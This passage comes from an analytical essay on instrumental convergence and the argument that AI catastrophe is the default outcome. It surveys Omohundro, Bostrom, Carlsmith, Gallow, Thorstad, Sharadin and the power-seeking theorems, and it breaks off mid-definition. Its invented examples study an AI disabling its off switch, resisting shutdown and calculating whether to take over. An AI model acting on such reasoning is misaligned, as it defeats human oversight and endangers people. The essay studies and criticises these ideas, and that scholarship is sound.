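# Instrumental convergence as an independent foundation for the claim that AI catastrophe is the default outcome

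## The default claim and the argument from convergent instrumental goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for achieving most final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it between 2007 and 2014 to predict how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would behave. It has since become a main support for the default claim, which holds that existential catastrophe is the expected result of superintelligent AI unless something specific prevents it. Superintelligent AI far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future.

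The default claim appears to depend on predicting the goals of an AI that nobody has yet built. Instrumental convergence interests defenders of the claim because it seems to make that prediction unnecessary.

### Goals, intelligence and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it serves its final goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal that many people share without feeling any urge towards it. Hardly anyone values filing for its own sake, but most people do it because not filing brings trouble that interferes with almost everything else they care about.

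The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could be brilliant in this sense and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Objective moral truths would not refute the thesis, since an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

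Müller and Cannon object to how arguments about AI risk use the orthogonality thesis. These arguments combine it with the prediction that AI will outgrow human control. Müller and Cannon argue that this prediction concerns general intelligence, while the thesis concerns only the narrower skill of choosing means to an end. A possible reply, drawn from Bostrom's paper, is that a system could be very powerful without being fully rational in some richer sense. A more basic limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible and assigns no probability to any goal. Someone who accepts it can therefore still expect the AI systems that people actually build to have benign goals.

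Formal work on convergence usually describes choice in terms of expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a higher number means that the agent prefers that outcome. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = Σ (probability of outcome, given the act) × (utility of outcome)

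In an invented example, an AI's final goal is to calculate digits of pi, and its utility is the number of digits in trillions. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 20% chance that its operators stop it at 1 trillion digits and an 80% chance that it reaches 10 trillion, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2. Disabling the switch would take effort worth half a trillion digits but guarantee the other 9.5 trillion, for an expected utility of 9.5. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore disable the switch, even though its utility function has no term for survival or for hostility to the operators. If disabling the switch took effort worth 2 trillion digits instead, the expected utility of doing so would be 8.0, and the agent would leave the switch alone.

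An agent can maximise expected utility whatever its ranking of outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, therefore treats expected utility maximisation as an assumption about how an agent chooses, separate from any assumption about its final goals. An argument without premises about goals would depend on this separation.

### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. The paper describes several "drives" that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The standard example is a chess-playing robot. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case for self-preservation to this example. A robot with the goal of playing good chess should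 try to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, gives the fuller reasoning. It begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. A powerful system's possible actions include changing its own software and hardware. A better algorithm would improve its performance from then on, so the system has a strong reason to improve itself. An accidental change to its goals would do damage for just as long, so it also has reason to work out exactly what its goals are and to protect them.

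Omohundro then argued that self-improvement pushes a system towards maximising expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles, spending time and energy without being better off by its own standards. A system that inspects its own design can look for all such weaknesses, whereas markets and natural selection remove only those that a competitor currently exploits. The remaining drives follow quickly. A chess robot has reason to protect itself, because it can't win games once it is destroyed, and to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because they help with almost any goal. If it cares only about chess, it has no reason of its own to avoid hurting others to get them.

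Omohundro noted exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. For instance, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and show it to others, because a credible threat deters attack. He also did not conclude that disaster was coming. He ended the talk by calling for careful design and hoping that systems combining AI with human values could have wisdom as well as intelligence.

### Bostrom's five convergent goals

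Bostrom gave the idea its present name and wording. He held that achieving certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many final goals and in many situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these instrumental goals. He named five, each with qualifications.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
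| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act later to bring its goal about | Goals that do not concern the future; software that can copy itself and has no need of any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping final goals unchanged) | A future self with the same final goals will go on working for them | An agent that gains trust in a bargain by changing its goals, or saves the cost of storing them |
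| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning finds better means | An agent with reliable advisers, or one for which thinking costs more than it brings in |
| Technological perfection | Better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values | Tools that cost more to develop and learn than they return |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project | Agents without cheap means of expansion, or with rivals of similar power |

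Resource acquisition matters most for the default claim, because people need many of the same resources. Bostrom argued that even an AI with modest goals could have reason to acquire a great deal. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that all meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check is less useful than the one before. But if acquiring resources sacrifices nothing the AI cares about, and no other act has a higher expected utility, it keeps acquiring them and checking. An AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet could likewise have reason to collect resources from distant galaxies, to compute better uses for the planet and to defend it.

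The 2012 paper cautiously concludes from this that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate pi would leave human interests alone. If it came to expect more digits from a world without people, it would stop cooperating. Bostrom presented this as a danger of relying on instrumental reasons to keep an AI well behaved, and did not estimate how likely such a situation is.

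### What the default claim rests on in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom (2014) went further in *Superintelligence*. Chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", opens with an argument that has three supports. The first is that the earliest superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it shape the future without effective opposition. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that such a system need not value what thoughtful humans value. A system that values only the digits of pi would be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. The third is convergence, which explains why even a goal as dull as calculating pi would be dangerous. Bostrom adds that human bodies consist of useful atoms and that people depend on many local resources, so humanity could quickly become extinct.

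The AI's lead lets it succeed and also strengthens the case for convergence, because Bostrom grants that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. His strongest statements about unlimited resource acquisition concern a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals. A reader who expects many AI systems of comparable strength therefore has grounds to doubt the convergence premise as well as the prediction that one AI would win.

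Bostrom also qualified the conclusion at nearly every step. He wrote that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome". The first superintelligence "may" shape the future and "could easily" have goals unlike ours. He then acknowledged loose ends, in particular whether a project could prevent its AI from gaining a decisive lead or give it acceptable values. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a formal reconstruction of the book's reasoning, keeps the word "plausible" in the thesis. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes the sentence without it, which makes Bostrom sound more certain than he was, though Gallow notes that Bostrom hedges most of his claims and never formulates the argument carefully in the book. Gallow contrasts him with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that the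 most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

### Three meanings of "default"

Bostrom and Yudkowsky differ in their confidence and in what they mean by "default." The word has at least three meanings in this debate, and evidence for a claim in one sense may do little to support the claim in the others.

"Default" can mean what happens without special effort. Omohundro's drives are defaults in this sense, since they appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and Bostrom says that the first superintelligence may have a strange final goal "absent a special effort". Such claims are conditional, so they don't by themselves show that the outcome is likely. An airliner with nobody at the controls will eventually crash, but passengers expect to land because they know there are pilots.

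It can also mean the most likely outcome, all things considered, as it does in Yudkowsky's statement. This claim follows from the conditional one only with the added premise that the special effort will be missing or will fail. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* makes that premise explicit, stating that belief in a high probability of doom requires both that extinction is the default outcome of getting superhuman AI wrong and that we are not prepared. In Tarsney's account of the wider argument, a default tendency to seek power likewise leads to catastrophic risk only if developers cannot be confident of having trained the tendency out before release, and if a superhuman AI that values power would endanger humanity.

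Finally, a default can be the position that stands until someone rebuts it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deliberately place the burden of proof on those who doubt the risk. They consider four ways humanity might survive (a technical barrier, a ban on research, AI systems with compatible goals, or reliable oversight) and raise difficulties for each. This method exposes assumptions that optimists often leave unstated. But a burden of proof is a rule for debate, and assigning it to one side does not make the other side more likely to be right. Others assign it the opposite way. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "default view" for the opinion that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. A commenter on the forum post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* observed that whoever gets to choose the baseline is "the sovereign".

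The default claim, as defined at the start of this section, has a conditional part (unless something specific prevents it) and a predictive part (we should expect catastrophe). An argument for the claim has to support both. Showing that catastrophe would follow if nobody took precautions doesn't establish what we should expect in a world where many people are taking them.

### The charge of begging the question

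An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant. The charge is easiest to see against a simple argument for the default claim, such as the one the research group AI Impacts lays out in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*. Its premises are that some superhuman AI systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad enough to cause extinction if achieved, and that the systems will probably achieve them. It concludes that the future will probably be that bad by default. The conclusion follows, but most people who doubt it doubt the premise about bad goals, and repeating that premise with the word "default" attached gives them no new reason to accept it. AI Impacts judges the argument's strength by how probable each premise is.

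The orthogonality thesis does not solve this problem, because a skeptic can agree that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible and still ask why anyone should expect one.

Instrumental convergence appeals to defenders of the default claim because it starts from goals that seem harmless. Crawford (2023), who is sceptical of the argument, summarises it as follows. An AI that plays chess, fetches coffee or calculates pi can do better with improved hardware, and fails if someone shuts it down or gives it a different task. It therefore has reason to improve itself, protect itself and gather resources, whatever its task. Crawford sums up the lesson that others draw as "There are no safe goals!" Tarsney describes the appeal in more measured terms, as the idea that even if we knew nothing about an agent's final goals, we could predict something about its instrumental goals, provided that it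 is at least minimally rational. If that is right, the defender of the default claim needs to assume only that the AI wants something, without having to say what.

### The argument in steps

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they wanted to engage with people who predict catastrophe but found no standard argument to respond to. The version of the argument for catastrophe that relies on instrumental convergence alone can take the following form.

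1. **Agency premise.** The AI has goals and reliably chooses the best means to them.
2. **Ignorance premise.** We should treat the AI's final goals as if they were a random draw from the possible ones.
3. **Usefulness claim.** Having power, resources or continued existence would help achieve most final goals.
4. **Pursuit claim.** Agents with most final goals would in fact pursue those things, given costs, risks and alternatives.
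5. **Conflict premise.** An AI's gain in power comes at humanity's expense.
6. **Conclusion.** Existential catastrophe is what to expect from superintelligent AI unless something specific prevents it.

The agency premise and the usefulness claim together are the grounds for the pursuit claim, although Gallow disputes that inference because something worth having may not be worth what it takes to get. The ignorance premise takes the argument from a claim about most goals to a claim about this AI. If 95% of possible final goals favoured gathering resources and the AI's goal were a random draw, there would be a 95% chance that its goal favoured gathering resources too. But if the goal comes from a training process that selects heavily from the remaining 5%, the 95% figure is no guide to what the AI's goal favours. The conflict premise makes the AI's behaviour a problem for people. In *Counterarguments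 to the basic AI x-risk case*, AI Impacts gives the example of one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two agents are still at odds if each project might fail for lack of energy.

The five premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because an AI could pursue power in modest amounts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the argument also needs the catastrophic pursuit claim, which says that agents would pursue instrumental goals so far that success would permanently disempower or destroy humanity. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which defends the default claim, concedes that instrumental convergence of some kind is not sufficient. It says the argument needs "catastrophic instrumental convergence", in which a wide variety of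 ends imply strategies that kill everyone, given the opportunity. The argument therefore also requires that an AI have that opportunity. The numbered version assumes this by using the word "superintelligent", whereas Bostrom argued at length for a decisive lead.

Fuller arguments for AI risk rely only partly on convergence. Thorstad works from one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises: that powerful AI agents will become feasible to build by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to build them, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, that the problem will grow until humanity loses all power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. According to Thorstad, defenders rely on convergence for the premises about the difficulty of alignment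 and about power-seeking. The other four need other kinds of evidence, including technological and economic forecasts.

Convergence is an independent foundation only if someone who doubts that AI systems will have dangerous goals can accept its premises without first giving up that doubt. Such a person can accept the usefulness claim, since one can agree that resources help with most projects and remain optimistic about AI. The ignorance premise is harder to accept as neutral, even though it names no goal, because a random draw from all possible goals would very rarely produce one that gives human welfare much weight. Someone who is optimistic because developers choose and train an AI's goals has no reason to grant it. The premise also depends on the orthogonality thesis, because if high intelligence brought good values with it, a random draw would be the wrong model for a superintelligence.

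To support the default claim, the conclusion would also have to be strong enough. Gallow counts an act as convergent, in a minimal sense, if an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it than if all its options were equally likely. With ten options, an 11% chance would qualify. Such a bias would be a real discovery about rational agents, but it would leave an 89% chance that the agent does something else.

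## From useful means to means that an agent will pursue

Having power is one thing and trying to get it is another, and instrumental convergence can be a thesis about either. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the usefulness, pursuit and catastrophic pursuit claims can take this exact form:

- **Usefulness claim.** For most final goals, an agent is more likely to achieve the goal if it has power than if it lacks it.
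- **Pursuit claim.** For most final goals, the best act that seeks power has a higher expected utility than the best act that does not.
- **Catastrophic pursuit claim.** For most final goals, the best act of all seeks so much power that success would permanently disempower or destroy humanity.

"Power" here also covers resources and continued existence. Gallow calls the usefulness claim the "convergent instrumental value thesis" and keeps the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the pursuit claim. Thorstad calls the three claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

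Bostrom's definition of the thesis conflates the first two. He claims that attaining certain instrumental values would help with many final goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This sentence doesn't explain why agents would pursue whatever it would help them to have. Bostrom is more careful in his discussion, where he qualifies each of the five goals. For example, even an agent without rivals might decline to develop a technology because it cares little about the distant future, because its values forbid the research, or because the technology threatens the agent's own stability. Later writers often define convergence as usefulness alone. Thorstad quotes three recent examples, and observes that such writers then assume or argue that agents will pursue what is useful.

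A defender can avoid having to infer pursuit from usefulness by defining convergence in terms of pursuit. In Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, a kind of strategy is convergent if the best policies for most "compactly describable" goals are likely to belong to it. A policy is best only if it beats the alternatives once its drawbacks are counted, so no further inference is necessary. But this definition is harder to satisfy, because the fact that energy is useful for most projects does not show that the best policy for most projects is to gather a great deal of it.

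### Costs, risks and alternatives

Gallow uses himself to illustrate the gap between a means being useful and an agent pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail anyway. He warns that the common phrase "the AI will be incentivised to get resources" can mean either that the resources would be valuable to the AI if it had them, or that trying to get them would be rational. People tend to argue for the first claim and then rely on the second.

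*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a 2024 essay by Carlsmith, is more sympathetic to the argument for AI risk. In a discussion below the essay, Carlsmith points out that most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The money is equally useful in both cases, and only the effort needed to get it differs.

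An invented example shows how much depends on that price. Suppose an agent measures how well it achieves its final goal on a scale from 0 to 1. If it leaves things alone, it expects 0.90. If it makes a bid for power, it gets 0.99 if the bid succeeds and 0.20 if the bid fails, perhaps because its operators shut it down. Where *p* is the probability of success,

EU(bid) = 0.99*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.79*p*

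The bid is better than leaving things alone only if 0.20 + 0.79*p* is greater than 0.90, so *p* must exceed 0.70/0.79, or about 89%. An agent with an 80% chance of seizing power would not try, even though it would be better off with that power.

Now suppose that leaving things alone yields only 0.30. The threshold becomes 0.10/0.79, or about 13%, and an agent with a one-in-five chance would make the attempt. In general,

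threshold = (value of leaving things alone − value of failure) / (value of success − value of failure)

| Situation | Leave things alone | Success | Failure | Bid only if success is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is already doing well | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 89% |
| The agent is doing badly | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 13% |
| The agent is doing well, and failure costs it little | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 36% |
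| The agent is doing well, but dislikes what the bid involves (a cost of 0.05 either way) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 95% |

In every row, success is better than leaving things alone, so the usefulness claim holds. But the usefulness claim doesn't establish what any of these agents will do. To establish the pursuit claim, a defender has to show that, for most goals, the agent's chance of success in its actual situation is above the threshold for that goal.

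Some goals have no threshold, because even a successful bid would leave the agent worse off. Gallow notes that if an AI's only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind or hoarding resources would delay the milk. Carlsmith gives the case of an AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes. Extra computing power would help in principle, but the AI may not have time to break into servers to get it.

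Carlsmith's own framework, which he developed further in February 2025, has the same structure as the calculation. He compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best alternative and asks how much the AI wants the power, how likely it thinks success is, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. He illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live under a false name in another country. Whether she tries depends partly on how much she likes her job. Her employer can therefore discourage her by improving security or treating her better. Carlsmith expects a similar mix of restricting an AI's options and shaping its motives to be useful for AI safety.

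### Several goals at once, and how much power

Thorstad argues that the move from usefulness to pursuit also fails because agents usually care about several things, unlike the agent in the numerical example, which cares about only one. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who considered only his need for money would wrongly predict that he would rob the bank.

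A defender can reply that one utility function may cover all of an agent's goals, including its scruples. This is correct, and it successfully defends the formal statement of the pursuit claim. But it gives less support to the examples that make the claim persuasive, because they describe agents with a single aim, such as playing chess or calculating pi, and nothing to weigh against it.

Thorstad then asks how much power an agent would seek. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would be willing to disempower humanity to get what it wants. Thorstad describes two ways this could be true. An AI might give much less weight than it should to the harm of disempowering humanity, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting".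 Or it might value something else so highly that a feasible gain in it outweighs the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

Another invented calculation shows the difference between the two. Let an AI's utility be *D* + *wH*, where *D* measures its success at calculating pi, *H* is 1 if people keep control of their future and 0 if they lose it, and *w* is the weight the AI gives to their keeping it. Suppose that a takeover is certain to succeed and would raise *D* from 0.90 to 0.99. The AI would gain 0.09 and lose *w*, so it takes over only if *w* is below 0.09. An AI with a weight of 0.05 takes over for this small improvement, while an AI with a weight of 10 leaves people alone. But if *D* has no upper limit, and a takeover would raise it by 1,000 by giving the AI the resources of other galaxies, the AI with a weight of 10 takes over as well. A concern for people that prevents a takeover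 in one situation can therefore be far too weak in another where the AI has more to gain.

Such cases give the defender a serious argument, because they show that an AI can be dangerous without being indifferent to people. But they depend on the AI having a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. If the AI can almost fully achieve its goal with what it already has, a modest concern for people is enough to prevent this danger.

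### Whether costs shrink as capability grows

People turn down many opportunities for power because pursuing them would be exhausting or dangerous. A common reply to Gallow's billionaire is that a superintelligence could pursue the same opportunities with little effort or risk. Bostrom gives the example of a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself. Once an AI can build one, a single launch could secure a large part of the observable universe, so even a marginal use for those resources would justify the effort. Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion, because an agent that gives less weight to later events would discount both the benefit of a probe launched 100 million years from now and the effort of launching it by roughly the same factor.

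Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so any claim that costs are low for a superintelligence is a claim about its desires. The orthogonality thesis is supposed to rule out such claims. For all we know in advance, an AI that wants to calculate pi might strongly prefer not to take time away from calculating.

Gallow's answer is right about some of a plan's drawbacks but not others. Whatever an agent wants, greater ability can reduce the plan's chance of failure, the hours it takes and the fuel it burns. Ability does not reduce an agent's dislike of the plan itself, and Gallow is right that we cannot assume this dislike is small. But if we know nothing about the agent's desires, we also cannot assume that it dislikes the plan rather than likes it, so his answer does not settle how large this drawback is. His formal work on randomly chosen desires addresses that question.

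Carlsmith sets out conditions under which the reply would succeed. If an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways, it would not need to worry about failure. Its scruples about particular methods would also matter less, because it could probably find one they allow. An AI trained never to lie, for instance, might find a plan that does not count as lying by its own definition. Such an AI would take over if it saw even a slight advantage in doing so. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first superintelligence would be in this position, but not at all obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already be working on security and oversight. For less powerful systems, he sees no very clean argument, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. He also acknowledges that the discussion of convergence was among the weakest parts of his 2021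 report on power-seeking.

Even in the easy case, the AI has to prefer the world after a takeover to the best world it can get without one. An AI that cares whether people keep control of their future has a reason to reject every method of takeover, because they all end with people losing control. Barnett, replying to Carlsmith's 2024 essay, adds that the advantage of taking over can shrink as the AI becomes more capable. An AI able to seize everyone's property might also be able to get very rich through trade and law, and buy its paperclips. In the numerical example, suppose that greater ability raises the chance of a successful bid to 98% but also raises the value of leaving things alone to 0.98. The agent would then need a 98.7% chance of success, so it still does not bid.

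Another commenter on the essay expected the reverse: such an AI would place almost no value on any benign alternative because its values would hardly overlap with ours. If so, the threshold is low and the danger is real. But this is an assumption about the AI's goals, and instrumental convergence was meant to make such assumptions unnecessary.

### When "power" makes the usefulness claim trivial

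The usefulness claim can also be less informative than it looks. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then power is useful to every agent by definition. Gallow points out that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, as long as having them has no drawbacks. That is no reason to expect superintelligent robots to acquire either.

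On this definition, what counts as power also depends on the agent's goals. For an AI that wants only to calculate undisturbed, power might be a reliable processor in a locked room. The definition therefore gives no reason to think that the AI's power would leave people worse off. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents converge on power, but argues that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals, which may limit what the claim can predict.

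Some formal work defines power as having more options. This makes the claim that power is useful substantive, but Gallow doubts that it always holds, because choosing among many options takes time, and having more options than everyone else can cause resentment and competition. Thorstad objects that the best-known power-seeking theorem measures power by an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent that gets into a better position to save the whales also counts as seeking power.

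A third approach is to list recognisable things such as money, weapons, computing hardware and control over other people. People could plainly lose these to an AI. But nothing in the definition of money makes it useful for a given goal, so the defender has to argue that it is useful and then that an agent would pursue it. An argument equivocates if it uses the broad definition to show that every agent wants power and the list to show that people should be afraid. The word "disempowerment" is also ambiguous. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Adam Bales that separates three senses of it, and notes that much of what they cover could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

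### What it takes to promote a goal

The idea that some things are worth having whatever one's aims is older than the debate about AI. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people need certain "primary goods" whatever their conception of a good life, and used this to defend principles of justice. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, discusses this history and asks what Bostrom needs to reach a much darker conclusion from a similar starting point.

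Philosophers commonly hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if, and only if, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to open an umbrella, unless the umbrella is full of holes. In Sharadin's reconstruction, Bostrom adds the premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal, and concludes that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to do so. Whether this premise is true depends on what "promote" means, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of promotion supports it.

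On probabilistic accounts, an act promotes a goal if it raises the agent's chance of achieving that goal above some baseline. Philosophers have struggled to choose the baseline. One option is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. But suppose a job applicant will get the post only by not following up on the application. Doing nothing guarantees the job, yet it doesn't count as promoting that goal, because it can't raise the applicant's chance above the baseline. Another option is the chance of success just before the act. An academic who will probably publish regularly may have a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing sporadically would lower that to 75%, so it would count as working against tenure, even though the chance would be only 0.1% if the academic never published.

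Sharadin's solution is to say that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with another act. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes getting tenure, and publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not. Bostrom's premise then needs a comparison as well, and Sharadin finds none that is both true and alarming:

- Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* promotes almost any goal. But this is dangerous only if an AI has to choose between everything and nothing. Sharadin compares it to the news that a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. It should worry his neighbours only if those are likely to be the only items on the menu. One could even keep AI systems out of such a choice by giving them a basic income.
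- Acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be a dangerous thing for almost every AI to have reason to do. But for many goals it does not help. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming extremely rich.

A defender of convergence can accept the need for comparisons, since an agent that maximises expected utility compares all its options anyway. The defender must then show that, for most goals, extreme acquisition beats every alternative, including moderate acquisition. Arbital's definition already requires this. Sharadin's argument therefore shows that the case for convergence is missing a step, but not that the step is impossible.

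Bostrom's example of the AI with 32 paperclips suggests that extra resources can make success slightly more certain for most goals without a tight deadline. Many goals that look as easy as buying gum would then give an AI some reason to keep acquiring resources. But Sharadin thinks that such reasons are probably extremely weak, and a tiny gain in certainty determines what an agent does only when acquiring more resources has an even smaller downside for it.

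On the other account, which Sharadin has helped to develop, an act promotes a goal if it improves the "fit" between the goal and the world, making the world more like the way the goal represents it. Each grain of sand that an AI counts brings the world closer to one in which it has counted them all. An attraction of this account is that an agent can make progress towards a goal it cannot achieve, even though the probability of success stays at zero. Sharadin argues that this account blocks the dangerous conclusion about resources. Having $1,000,001 instead of $1,000,000 does not make the world any more like one in which he has bought his gum. Acquiring extreme wealth does not improve the fit unless the goal is about extreme wealth or requires it.

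This seems to prove too much. Holding a train ticket to Leeds does not resemble being in Leeds, but it would be odd to deny that a traveller going there has a reason to buy one. If the fit account explains that reason by including what the purchase leads to, it must also include the extra sand that an AI could count with more time and equipment. Sharadin anticipates part of this reply. Supporters of the fit account usually accept that raising the probability of success can also promote a goal, and he argues that this leads back to comparisons between acts. The objection to Bostrom therefore rests mainly on those comparisons.

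They are hardest to apply to open-ended goals such as calculating pi, where an agent could always use more resources. Sharadin replies that even when having extreme resources would be better, pursuing them may not be, because the pursuit is harder than a moderate one and can fail in more damaging ways. A defender who accepts Carlsmith's easy case can answer that the extra risk would be negligible for a sufficiently powerful AI. Sharadin also replies that the argument would still cover only agents with open-ended goals. Bostrom would have to show that most superintelligent agents will have such goals, and he gives no estimate of the proportion.

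## What the power-seeking theorems prove about optimal behaviour

Sharadin's objection means defenders of convergence must show that, for most final goals, gaining power beats the alternatives. Power-seeking theorems are attempts to prove such a result. The best known comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), who revised the paper heavily before it was published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Thorstad notes that most later theorems, including those of Turner and Tadepalli (2022) and Krakovna and Kramár (2023), build on the paper's model, though an older theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does not. Tarsney has since proposed a more general framework.

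Turner and colleagues study which acts are optimal, so their results bear on the pursuit claim as well as the usefulness claim. But the results apply only to agents that choose perfectly, and only under a particular meaning of "power".

### States, rewards and visits

The theorems describe an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making one choice after another. The process has a finite number of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and the action. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen at one moment, and an action is a move in some direction.

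A reward function assigns each state a number and represents the agent's final goal. The discount rate, γ (gamma), determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t of its full amount, so a reward two steps away counts for a quarter if γ is 0.5 and for 98% if γ is 0.99. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total discounted reward. An optimal agent is therefore an expected utility maximiser whose utility is total discounted reward.

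To compare agents with different goals, Turner and colleagues separate what an agent can do from what it wants. Each policy has a visit distribution, a list of how often the agent can expect to be in each state, with later visits discounted:

visits to state x = Σ γ^t × (probability that the agent is in x after t steps)

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 moves from a start state to state A and stays there. It makes 1 visit to the start and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to A. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. If the reward is 0 at the start and 0.5 at A, the value is 4.5.

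The visit distributions available to an agent depend on the environment and not on the agent's goal, so they give "having options" a precise meaning. Some options never matter and can be left out of the theorems. For example, an agent that could stay in either of two rooms never does strictly better by alternating between them than by staying in the better one.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure of it in capitals:

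POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for state s, and V(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy that starts there. The average is over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, because the total usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

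Suppose an agent has two choices. It can shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave, or carry on to a junction, from which it must go to A, B or C and stay there. Let D draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown offers no further choice, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. At the junction, the agent can pick the best of three end states, and the highest of three such rewards is 3/4 on average, so carrying on leads to more POWER than shutting down.

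This comparison depends on D. If D contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER possible, as the paper itself points out. A general claim needs a way to compare acts that does not depend on choosing a convenient D.

### What "most" means

The paper's solution is to shuffle rewards among states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions formed by rearranging its rewards among the states. The orbit of a distribution D is the set of all distributions formed by shuffling every reward function in D in the same way.

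Suppose the four end states in the example have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the start and the junction have a reward of 0. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders. An agent that discounts little (γ above 2/3) chooses the end state with the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal in only those 6 cases. An agent with a lower γ would prefer a reward of 2 from shutting down immediately to a reward of 3 that starts one step later. Strictly, an orbit also shuffles the rewards of the start and the junction. Six different rewards can be ordered in 720 ways, and if γ is close enough to 1, shutting down is optimal in 180 of them, which is again a quarter.

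Turner and colleagues define "most" as follows:

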